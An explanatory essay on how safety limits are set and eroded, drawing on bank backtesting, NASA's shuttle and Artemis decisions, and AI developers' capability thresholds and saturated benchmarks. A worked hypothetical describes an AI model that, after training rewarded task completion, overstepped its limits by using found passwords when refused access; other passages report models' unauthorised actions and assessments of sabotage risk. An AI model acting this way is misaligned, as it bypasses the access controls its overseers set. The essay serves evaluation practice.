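A correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of a penalty. The true figure is probably a little higher, because banks count exceptions twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had without trading that day, and use the larger count. A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone.

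Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. With a single cut-off at seven exceptions, regulators would reject only 1.4% of correct models, but they would accept 37.5% of models that produce three times as many exceptions as they should. The committee therefore rejected a single cut-off. In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the capital requirement but also encourages the bank to present more information about its model. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the model. The bank must explain every exception, even in the green zone.

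Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's estimates cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If results follow a bell curve, raising the estimates by about 13% would restore 99% coverage, so the penalty for five exceptions is 13%.

These multipliers are in the current Basel standard, which countries are starting to apply at different times. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lists Canada and Japan among the countries that already apply it. The EU is due to follow in January 2027, and the UK expects to apply the rules for banks' own models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date. The older scale, in *Article 366 Regulatory back testing and multiplication factors*, starts from a multiplier of 3 and adds 0.40 for five exceptions and 1.00 for ten, which are the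 same percentage increases as in the new scale.

People can still relax a rule they agreed in advance. When the pandemic shook markets in 2020, many exceptions reflected market conditions more than problems with the models. The EU rule in Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020) let supervisors ignore exceptions from 2020 and 2021, but only in individual cases and only if a faulty model had not caused them. Supervisors therefore needed evidence about the cause, and the rule had an end date. It is still hard to say whether a model that didn't allow for a pandemic was faulty.

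No AI developer releases 250 models a year, so developers can't copy the 250-day sample. They can instead test one model on thousands of tasks and agree in advance how many failures will lead to an investigation and how many will stop a release.

### An alert threshold below the limit

A developer can also add an alert threshold, a level set below a capability threshold that triggers closer examination. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as points at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It sets each alert low enough that, if a model stays below it, no model developed before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. As a formula:

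alert threshold = capability threshold − most progress expected before the next test − measurement error

Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 80, models gain up to 3 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and the error is 4 points. The developer should then set the alert at 80 − 9 − 4 = 67. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the developer must either lower the alert to 58 or keep it at 67 and test every six weeks. The method depends on fairly smooth progress and gives no protection against a jump of 20 points.

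Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still hadn't published a safety report. When the model card came out, it showed that the model had crossed the alert threshold for a critical level called Cyber Uplift 1. At the time, a model reached this level if its help could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more.

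The model had solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google considered the hard ones representative of real attacks, and concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level but a revised version might within months. Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In May it repeated some of the tests on an updated version, which solved 5 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard challenges, so there was no sign of rapid improvement.

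In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) treated the alert as one of several signs that companies were close to their own thresholds and must be ready to hold a model back. They also called for safety margins and for independent bodies to help set the thresholds. The case supports their concern about independence, since Google's alert thresholds were internal and outsiders couldn't check how close the model had come to them.

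In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro also crossed the alert threshold, solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This left the old test little room to measure further progress. Google had expected this and had already commissioned the 13 harder challenges, which supported its conclusion that the model was still below the critical level. Google then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro extra testing because its predecessor had crossed the alert threshold. Google's model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. By September 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

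The alert therefore gave Google about a year and a half to prepare, and by November 2025 it had a harder test ready. Without one, Google could not have told from the score of 11 out of 12 how capable the model was.

Version 2.0 of the framework was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold. Version 3.0, of September 2025, redefined Cyber Uplift 1 as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Not reached" therefore meant something different for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

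The effect was more striking for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that alert threshold, and at first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new framework, although it scored higher than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another. Google DeepMind says this is because the new framework is better calibrated to real harm. That may be right, but simply loosening the alert would have produced the same result. Publishing both models' results under both versions of the framework would have shown which explanation was correct.

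Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. They apply to weapons, AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

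Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may adjust an alert if faster progress has made the margin too small. It may also update an alert that a model has already passed, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Updating a passed alert can be sensible, because an alert that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. But raising an alert uses up some of the margin, so the developer should first use a harder test to show that the margin was larger than it had thought.

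### A worked case: unauthorised actions double

AI developers also measure how often a model takes unauthorised actions. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon took 26% fewer actions beyond the scope of its task than Argon did, and that alerts about serious misbehaviour during coding work fell by almost 80%. These percentages don't show whether the changes are larger than chance would produce, because that depends on the number of incidents.

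A hypothetical developer tests each model on 10,000 office and programming tasks, with a limit of 100 tasks (1%) in which the model takes an unauthorised action. The last four models took unauthorised actions in 18, 23, 19 and 20 tasks. The new model did so in 40 (0.4%), which is well within the limit but double the previous average.

The developer had agreed in advance to use the same probabilities as the Basel test. If the true rate is 20 per 10,000, the amber zone starts at 28 and the red zone at 39, so 40 is red. With only 1,000 tasks per model, a doubling from 2 to 4 would have been green. The rule triggers an investigation here, but whether the model passes still depends on the 1% limit.

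To check the measurement, evaluators read all 40 transcripts and find six grader errors, in which the user had given permission earlier in the conversation. They also read the previous model's 20 and find three errors. The corrected counts are 34 and 17, so the rate is still double the previous model's.

**The cause.** They sort the incidents by type:

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
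| Changed a file outside its assigned folder | 15 | 14 |
| Was refused access, then used a password it found elsewhere | 2 | 20 |

The total has doubled because one type of incident has become much more common. In 110 of the 10,000 tasks, the model was refused access and could find a password. The new model used the password in 18% of these tasks, compared with 2% for the previous model. A copy of the new model saved before the last stage of training also used it in about 2%. That stage had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, regardless of how it did so. When the developer repeats the stage without rewarding solutions that use a found password, the rate stays near 2%, which confirms that rewarding those solutions caused the increase.

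To test the worst case, the evaluators write 1,000 new tasks that all contain a refusal and a password within reach. The model uses the password in 180 of them. It passed the original test because only 1.1% of the tasks there were like this. At a company where 10% were, its rate of unauthorised actions would be about 1.9%, nearly twice the limit. It would exceed the limit wherever such tasks made up more than about 5% of the work.

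The developer expects the model to handle a million tasks a day. If 1.1% of them give it a chance to use a password it shouldn't, it will do so about 2,000 times a day. A monitor blocks 90% of these attempts, which leaves 200 a day, and the security team can investigate and undo only about ten of them.

The developer can't widen the threshold because the worst case is over the limit. Tightening the overall limit to 30 would fail this model, but a later one could pass with 20 stolen passwords and five misplaced files. The better response is to keep the 1% limit and add a criterion for passwords. For no more than ten cases a day to remain after monitoring, the model must use a found password in less than about 0.9% of the tasks where one is available. The developer therefore requires no more than three cases in 1,000 such tasks, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.8%.

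The previous model, at 2%, would probably fail this criterion too. The developer has to train the new model to stop when it is refused access, rather than simply go back to the version saved before the last stage of training. The developer also has to decide what to do about the previous model, which customers are already using.

The developer knows what caused the 40 and doesn't want the behaviour to continue, so by Regier's third question it should remove the cause and keep the 40 out of the baseline, leaving the expected range unchanged. Adding the 40 would raise the average from 20 to 24 and move the start of the amber zone to 32 or 33, which would make the next increase harder to notice.

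## Widening a limit to fit what was observed

NASA has twice lost a space shuttle and its seven astronauts after accepting damage that the designers had not allowed for. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, and Columbia during its return to Earth in February 2003. In both cases managers had widened the limit on acceptable damage in small steps, and much of their evidence for each step was that earlier flights had returned safely.

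### How Challenger's limit moved

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between cases, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both rings. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected gas to reach the rings, so the limit on erosion was in effect zero.

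*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces what happened to that limit.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring. | It left the damage out of the next flight's readiness review. |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints. | It accepted that later flights might have erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches. |
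| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time. | It called the risk acceptable. |
| April 1985 | One primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring behind it had lost 0.032 inches. | It barred launches until someone solved the problem, then waived the bar for every later flight. |

The 0.090-inch figure came from a calculation of the most rubber that a jet of gas could remove. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held its seal, which left a margin of about 5%. In another test, the tolerable loss was 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the commission that 0.125 inches was about two and a half times the worst erosion in the joints between the cases.

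The April 1985 flight should have ended confidence in the calculation. The erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum, because the calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal. The damage was in a nozzle joint, and Mulloy applied the launch constraint only to nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that NASA had cleared the joints between the cases with the same kind of analysis, which was now suspect too.

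Mulloy blamed the leak test. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so NASA raised the test pressure for nozzle joints to 200, the pressure it already used for the joints between the cases. But higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and those holes let jets of gas reach the rings. After NASA adopted the higher-pressure test for the joints between the cases, the share of flights with damage at those joints rose from one in nine to more than half.

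NASA also kept counting on the secondary ring, although it had concluded in 1982 that this ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint open. A 1985 review still listed "redundancy" as a reason to fly.

Erosion got less attention as it became more common. The commission found that NASA followed up only on anomalies outside the "data base" of earlier flights, so major problems dropped out of the reporting system once they became familiar. NASA was judging anomalies against an expected range when it needed a requirement limit.

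On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of past flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. They had left out the undamaged flights. With those included, the joints between the cases had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because investigators chose the boundary after the accident. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (−1°C), far colder than on any earlier flight.

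### Why a third of the way through is not a safety factor of three

When officials cleared Challenger to fly, they noted that erosion on the January 1985 flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman explained their error in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report.

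A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the largest load its designers expect. If a bridge has to carry 10 tonnes and could carry 30 without damage, its safety factor is three. The surplus covers overloaded lorries and hidden flaws in the steel. If a 10-tonne lorry cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the expected load should not have cracked it at all. The O-rings were in the same position, because they were not expected to erode at all.

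The distance between the damage and the breaking point is a margin only if engineers can show that the next damage won't be much worse. To show this, they must understand what controls how deep the damage goes. Erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody could explain why.

NASA did have a formula, in which erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. But engineers had chosen the exponent to fit data from a similar material, and Feynman noted that some of those data points were twice the fitted value and others were half. If a prediction of 0.090 inches were too low by the same factor, the actual erosion would be 0.180 inches, well beyond the 0.125 that a ring had survived in the laboratory.

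### How foam became a maintenance matter

Columbia's written requirements said that no debris should come off the critical parts of the shuttle's large external fuel tank, which was coated in insulating foam. The heat-resistant tiles and panels on the shuttle itself only had to survive impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from 80 centimetres. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles.

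NASA's definitions made it easy to accept performance outside the limits. An in-family problem was supposed to be one that engineers had already experienced, analysed and understood, but managers could also approve such performance as in-family.

In 1983 a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches broke off the bipod ramp, near the point where the tank was attached to the shuttle. NASA repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the problem without addressing why the foam had come off. By 1990 staff were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning damage to repair before the next flight. In 1992, after the largest area of tile damage up to then, one NASA office called it an accepted risk and another said it wasn't a safety issue. These judgements conflict, because an accepted risk is still a danger. In 1993 managers closed two more cases partly on the grounds that the foam loss was "in-family",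 meaning within past experience.

The clearest example of the confusion of limits came in 1997, when Columbia returned with 308 marks, 109 of them more than an inch across. This was out-of-family compared with 71 similar flights, so NASA investigated. It changed the foam over the next nine flights, then declared that shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The board pointed out that this was only the level seen before. NASA was now using the expected range as its target and had stopped applying the requirement that no foam come off at all.

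In October 2002 another piece of the bipod ramp broke off and hit a booster. For the first time, managers did not classify a known loss of foam from that area as an anomaly. They asked for an analysis of the cause but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights. At the review before the first of those flights, a slide stated that the probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than before, which the board later pointed out meant it was just as high. NASA's safety office put the chance of the foam staying on at 99%, but the board found that foam had come off on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

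On the second flight, in January 2003, foam from the same place hit Columbia's wing. Managers treated the strike as a maintenance matter and declined to request pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it tore a hole about 16 inches across.

### The normalization of deviance

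In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes both accidents as cases of the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly reinterpret an unexpected departure from the design as acceptable, until it seems normal. The standard for each decision is whatever the last decision allowed, so nobody notices how far it has moved from the original.

On her account, each decision made sense to the engineers and managers at the time, and they weren't hiding anything. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested the latest fix had worked. Others looked like one-off events, and the rest became routine. Senior reviewers knew about the erosion and the foam, but they relied on the project teams for the analysis, so each review tended to confirm the last. Schedule pressure made it hard to stop for a problem that wasn't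 clearly dangerous, though NASA did halt flights when the threat was obvious, as with a cracked fuel duct.

The Columbia board reached much the same conclusions, but its report doesn't support them independently. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents.

Her account also suggests a partial reply. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. If NASA had waited to eliminate every departure from the design, the shuttle would never have flown. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page on risk engineering, notes that rules for complex systems are always incomplete, so operators sometimes have to depart from the plan. After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the departure that led to it and forget the hundreds that didn't.

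The foam requirement may also have been tighter than necessary, which Leveson and Katz accept as one reason for changing a limit. No flight met the requirement, so NASA couldn't use it to tell dangerous flights from safe ones, and most of the marks on the tiles were harmless. NASA would have had good reason to replace it with a limit on the size of foam pieces, based on what the wing could survive. Its mistake was to stop enforcing the old limit without finding out what the new one should be.

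### Evidence for a wider limit

Surviving a departure is usually only weak evidence that it is safe. Before Columbia's last flight, foam was known to have broken off the bipod ramp six times, and the shuttle survived each time. By the formula for a clean record, at 95% confidence, those six survivals are still consistent with a 39% chance that the next foam loss would be fatal. At the same confidence, the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one ruled out only failure rates above 12%. Both figures assume that the next flight will resemble the earlier ones, but Challenger's last launch was much colder than those before it.

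The laboratory tests on cut O-rings were reasonable evidence of how much erosion a joint could tolerate. But NASA had no reliable bound on how bad the erosion could get, and the margin of two and a half times that Mulloy quoted was relative to the worst erosion seen so far. For foam, NASA had no figure for either the damage the shuttle could tolerate or the worst case.

Permission to fly should also lapse when the explanation used to justify it makes a wrong prediction. NASA's explanation predicted that an O-ring would lose at most 0.090 inches, but one lost 0.171 inches.

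It also helps to ask whether the proposed limit would change if the surprising result had been slightly different. Feynman describes cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for a certain time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. The earliest cracks turned up after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA then set the limit at 1,375 seconds. If the first crack had turned up at 1,500 seconds, the limit would presumably have been 1,500, and a limit set this way can't protect against the result it was based on.

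NASA had a better argument for accepting cracks. A blade takes time to break after it cracks, so engineers could inspect the blades between flights and replace any cracked ones. Feynman conceded that this might be right. America's aviation regulator, which normally counted a crack as a failure, was considering a similar allowance for engines that had been carefully analyzed using known models, within the range of past experience and with thoroughly tested materials. Feynman judged that the shuttle's engine met none of those conditions. The same widening could have been justified for an engine that met them.

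### The Artemis heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. The heat shield of its Orion capsule was made of blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away. The capsule landed safely, but engineers found 103 places where charred material had broken off in pieces, which was not supposed to happen.

Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* describes the investigation. Orion had made a "skip" re-entry, bouncing off the upper atmosphere before coming down. Engineers reproduced the conditions by blasting samples with very hot gas in a test facility, and found that the skip had allowed gas to build up inside the Avcoat and crack it.

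NASA decided to fly Artemis II with four astronauts and the same kind of heat shield, but on a different re-entry path. It shortened the maximum distance the capsule could travel between entering the atmosphere and splashing down. According to its analysis, the shield would then spend less time in the temperature range that had caused the trouble. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called the decision "playing Russian roulette", the comparison Feynman had used for the O-rings.

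This objection had some merit, since NASA was again putting people behind a heat shield that had not behaved as designed, and Orion had never returned from the Moon by the new path. But engineers had found a cause, reproduced it on the ground and changed the flight to avoid it, so the case for flying didn't depend on Artemis I having landed safely. They had also made a testable prediction that a shorter path would reduce the damage.

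Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026. After a first inspection, NASA (2026) reported that char loss was much reduced and consistent with the ground tests. In its fuller review that autumn, NASA counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

The safe landing alone proved very little, because by the formula for a clean record a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The fall from 103 spots to nine is much better evidence, because NASA had predicted the direction of the change and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence would be stronger still if engineers had forecast that number before launch. Whether Camarda was right to object depends on how well NASA understood the worst case before the flight, since a bad decision can still turn out well.

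NASA is still examining samples of the shield. For Artemis III it has changed the design so that the blocks are more uniform and let gas through more consistently. That flight will stay in low Earth orbit, so the capsule will return more slowly than it would from the Moon, and the new shield's hardest test will come on a later mission. The number of spots NASA accepts on that mission should depend on how much char the shield can lose safely. Otherwise NASA could come to treat nine spots as normal, as it once treated 0.053 inches.

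### Losing two points at a time

A limit can also widen without anyone proposing it, if each new version only has to be about as good as the last. Suppose a developer tests whether its AI model refuses dangerous requests, and the first model refuses 98% of them. Because scores vary a little from test to test, the developer lets each release score up to two points below the one before.

| Release | Refused | Change from the last release | Change from the first model | Answered, per 1,000 dangerous requests |
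|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 98% | | | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | −2 | −2 | 40 |
| 2 | 94% | −2 | −4 | 60 |
| 5 | 88% | −2 | −10 | 120 |
| 10 | 78% | −2 | −20 | 220 |

All ten releases pass, although the last one answers 11 times as many dangerous requests as the first model did.

Real models would rarely lose the full two points every time, and gains would largely cancel out losses if the two were equally common. Scores would drift steadily only if something kept pushing them in one direction. Customer complaints about needless refusals could do this, because training a model to refuse less often may also make it answer a few more dangerous requests.

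Slow drift is hard to see from one release to the next. Suppose the developer uses 1,000 requests per test and the model's true refusal rate falls by half a point with each release. The standard error of the difference between two successive scores is about 0.7 points, so a half-point loss looks like noise. After ten releases the model refuses 93% of requests, five points less than the first model. That drop is more than five standard errors, so it is easy to detect.

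Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. When a good treatment already exists, it can be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning that it is worse than the existing one by no more than an agreed margin. Suppose the first drug helps 20 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does, and the margin is five. A second drug could pass while helping only 15 more. If researchers keep comparing each new drug with the one before it, the fifth could pass its test and work no better than a placebo.

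The usual remedy is to compare each new drug with the best treatment that has a proven effect, instead of the most recently approved one. The developer can do the same by keeping its first model as a fixed reference. The developer might allow a loss of up to two points per release and three points in total. In the table, release 1 would pass at 96% and release 2 would fail at 94%.

### "No worse than the previous model"

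Comparing an AI model with its predecessor helps show what has changed. Using that comparison as the pass criterion is risky, because the previous model may not have been safe enough.

In the found-passwords example, a new model that matched its predecessor's 2% rate would be no worse, but it would still produce more than twice as many incidents as the security team could handle.

An unchanged rate can also cause more harm than before. If a model takes a damaging action in one task out of 10,000, and customers increase their use from one million tasks a day to five million, damaging actions rise from 100 a day to 500. Each one may also be more serious if a new model has access to more systems. A model that answers the same share of dangerous requests as its predecessor is more dangerous if its answers are better.

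A developer therefore needs a limit based on harm, as well as any comparison with earlier models. If it makes an exception for one model, the exception should have an end date, and that model's results shouldn't set the standard for the next one.

A developer using a fixed reference has to keep a working copy of the old model and rerun it whenever the test changes, so that both scores come from the same version of the test. Eventually the old model won't be able to attempt many of the tasks that matter, and the developer will need a newer reference. The developer should still count the losses so far against the original limit. If the new reference is already two and a half points below the first model, only half a point of the original three-point allowance is left.

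## AI benchmarks that reach their ceiling

When new models can do nearly all of the tasks in a test, its scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and evaluators call the test saturated. In June 2026, for example, R&D World (2026) listed three Claude models with scores of 93.9%, 95.0% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The best model solved only about eight more tasks than the worst.

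### Why a score near 100% is only a lower bound

Statisticians call a measurement censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for someone who weighs 151 kg and someone who weighs 200 kg. A perfect test score is censored in the same way, and a nearly perfect one is only slightly more informative.

Suppose every question on a test is equally difficult, and each new model is one unit more able than the last. The formula from item response theory, the method behind the capability indexes, gives these scores:

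| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point |

The models improve at a constant rate, but anyone who looked only at the scores would think progress had almost stopped. Evaluators can use the formula to convert scores back into ability, but near the top a small error in the score becomes a large error in the ability estimate. With 200 questions, the standard error of that estimate is 0.14 units at a score of 50% and 0.41 units at 97%. If a model answers all 200 correctly, evaluators can be 95% confident that its ability is at least 4.2 units above the difficulty of the questions. But they can't put an upper limit on its ability, so they can't tell how much margin remains before a capability threshold.

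A saturated test also can't produce a surprisingly high result. If the last three models scored 88%, 92% and 96%, a straight-line trend predicts 100% for the next one. With an expected range of ± 3 points, a score would have to exceed 103% to be surprisingly high. A model far more capable than anyone expected would score 100%, the same as the prediction.

### The real ceiling is often below 100%

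A perfect model still loses marks if the answer key is wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports that leading models scored between 91% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude Mythos Preview scored 94.6%, missing about 11 questions. Only experts who recheck those questions can tell whether their answers are faulty, which would mean the model has reached the ceiling, or whether they are sound but very hard, so that a better model could still score higher.

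A model can score above a benchmark's estimated honest ceiling, the highest score possible without having seen the solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed. OpenAI judged that about 82 of them (59%) had descriptions or tests so faulty that even an excellent programmer would struggle to pass. That would put the honest ceiling near 84%, but Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, so it solved at least 59 of the 82. Either many of the faults were milder than OpenAI thought, or the model had seen solutions during training. OpenAI had found that several leading models could reproduce parts of the original solutions from memory.

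A low score can also be close to the ceiling. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, but thezvi notes that some of the tasks are impossible. If only 400 can be solved, the model solved 85% of those.

Human performance is a poor substitute for a known ceiling. Experts score about 65% on GPQA Diamond, and a developer that had treated this as the top of the scale could not have described the next 30 points. The human score also depends on who took the test and how long they had. Anthropic asked people taking a test of RNA sequence design to spend no more than two to three hours. It set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the best person's score. In one of eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 beat the best person at predicting how well sequences would work. That person may do many things in a laboratory that the test doesn't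 cover, so the result doesn't mean the model could replace them.

### Ruling out works in only one direction

A poor score on an easy test helps rule out a dangerous capability, but a good score doesn't show that the model has it, just as a student can pass a written driving test without being able to drive.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, it has a 99% chance of doing well on an easy test. When the test is new, half of harmless models also do well, so a poor result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 0.5% and a good result raises it to 33%. A few years later, 95% of harmless models do well. A good result then raises the chance only from 20% to 21%.

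The saturated test has therefore provided no evidence of danger, but the developer no longer has the reassurance of a poor result. Its decision now depends on the basis for the 20% figure, which may be little more than its own staff's opinion.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability reached their ceiling. Its 2025 policy included a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an argument identifying the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them.

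In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to saturating all of its tests of AI research. It also asked staff who used the model heavily how much it increased their productivity, and the median answer was a factor of two, with a mean above three. LessWrong user wunan reposted a response from Hjalmar Wijk, who thought that Anthropic had provided very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. He also suspected that the staff's estimates were too high.

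On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold either. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it now published one for Opus 4.6. The report met much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

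This was a sensible response to a saturated test, because it made the unanswerable question matter less. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that the model probably has no dangerous goals and couldn't easily hide them if it did. But this argument also depends partly on limits to capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, supports it partly by claiming that Opus 4.6 is unreliable on complex tasks and has limited ability to do long software projects. Such claims get weaker as models improve, for much the same reason the original tests saturated.

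In its February risk report, which covered all of its models, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It said it hoped to develop new methods as the existing ones saturated. In the meantime, it relied heavily on a staff survey.

### METR's review of the survey

In May 2026 METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. The survey had too few people, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". That can matter a great deal in a small survey, because if 15 out of 16 people say that a model can't replace a junior colleague, the sixteenth may have seen it do so.

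People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had cut the time they needed by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. In a survey METR published in May 2026, AI users' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than others. Different wording could therefore have changed Anthropic's result considerably.

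METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A survey that covers only whether a model can replace a researcher wouldn't detect that acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The absence of such reports is useful evidence, but it comes too late to help a developer decide on a release. METR said that if it had only had the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to anticipate changes Anthropic planned to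 make to the report, but still found the argument inadequately supported.

### CoBench and the 85% mark

By August 2026 Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, based on problems its engineers had solved. Anthropic gives the model a copy of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the engineers found the answer, and the model has to work out what caused the problem. Another model then compares its answer with the cause the engineers identified.

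In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its entire research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more, so it treats a lower score as evidence that a model can't do so. It doesn't claim that a model scoring 85% could replace anyone.

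The 85% figure is the weak point, because Anthropic's September system card presents it as a judgement and doesn't show a calculation. One can partly justify it. Anthropic's engineers solved every problem in the test, so as a group they should score close to 100%. They might fall short because the grader makes mistakes, they recorded the wrong cause, or the copied files lack something they used. Allowing 15 points for all this is plausible, but so is allowing 5 or 30.

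The group's score is also a demanding comparison. A single engineer who had never seen the problems might solve only 40% of them, in which case Model 2 would already be better than most individual engineers at this kind of work. Anthropic could test this by giving a sample of the problems to engineers who hadn't worked on them. That would use expensive staff time, but the 85% mark would then be based on evidence.

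Anthropic also left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. If it started with 1,000 problems and removed 400 for this reason, a model that solved 62.8% of the remaining 600 and all 400 removed problems would have solved about 78% of the original set. The filter leaves more room for scores to rise, but it also means that 62.8% is not the share of the company's problems that Model 2 can diagnose.

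Small differences in the score are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, although it scores slightly higher on Anthropic's general capability index. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 ended its investigations sooner. Model 2 fell 22 points short of the 85% mark, a much larger gap than these differences, so its result is reasonable evidence against full replacement unless the mark is far too high. But Model 2 gained eight points over Mythos Preview, and three more gains of that size would take a model past the mark.

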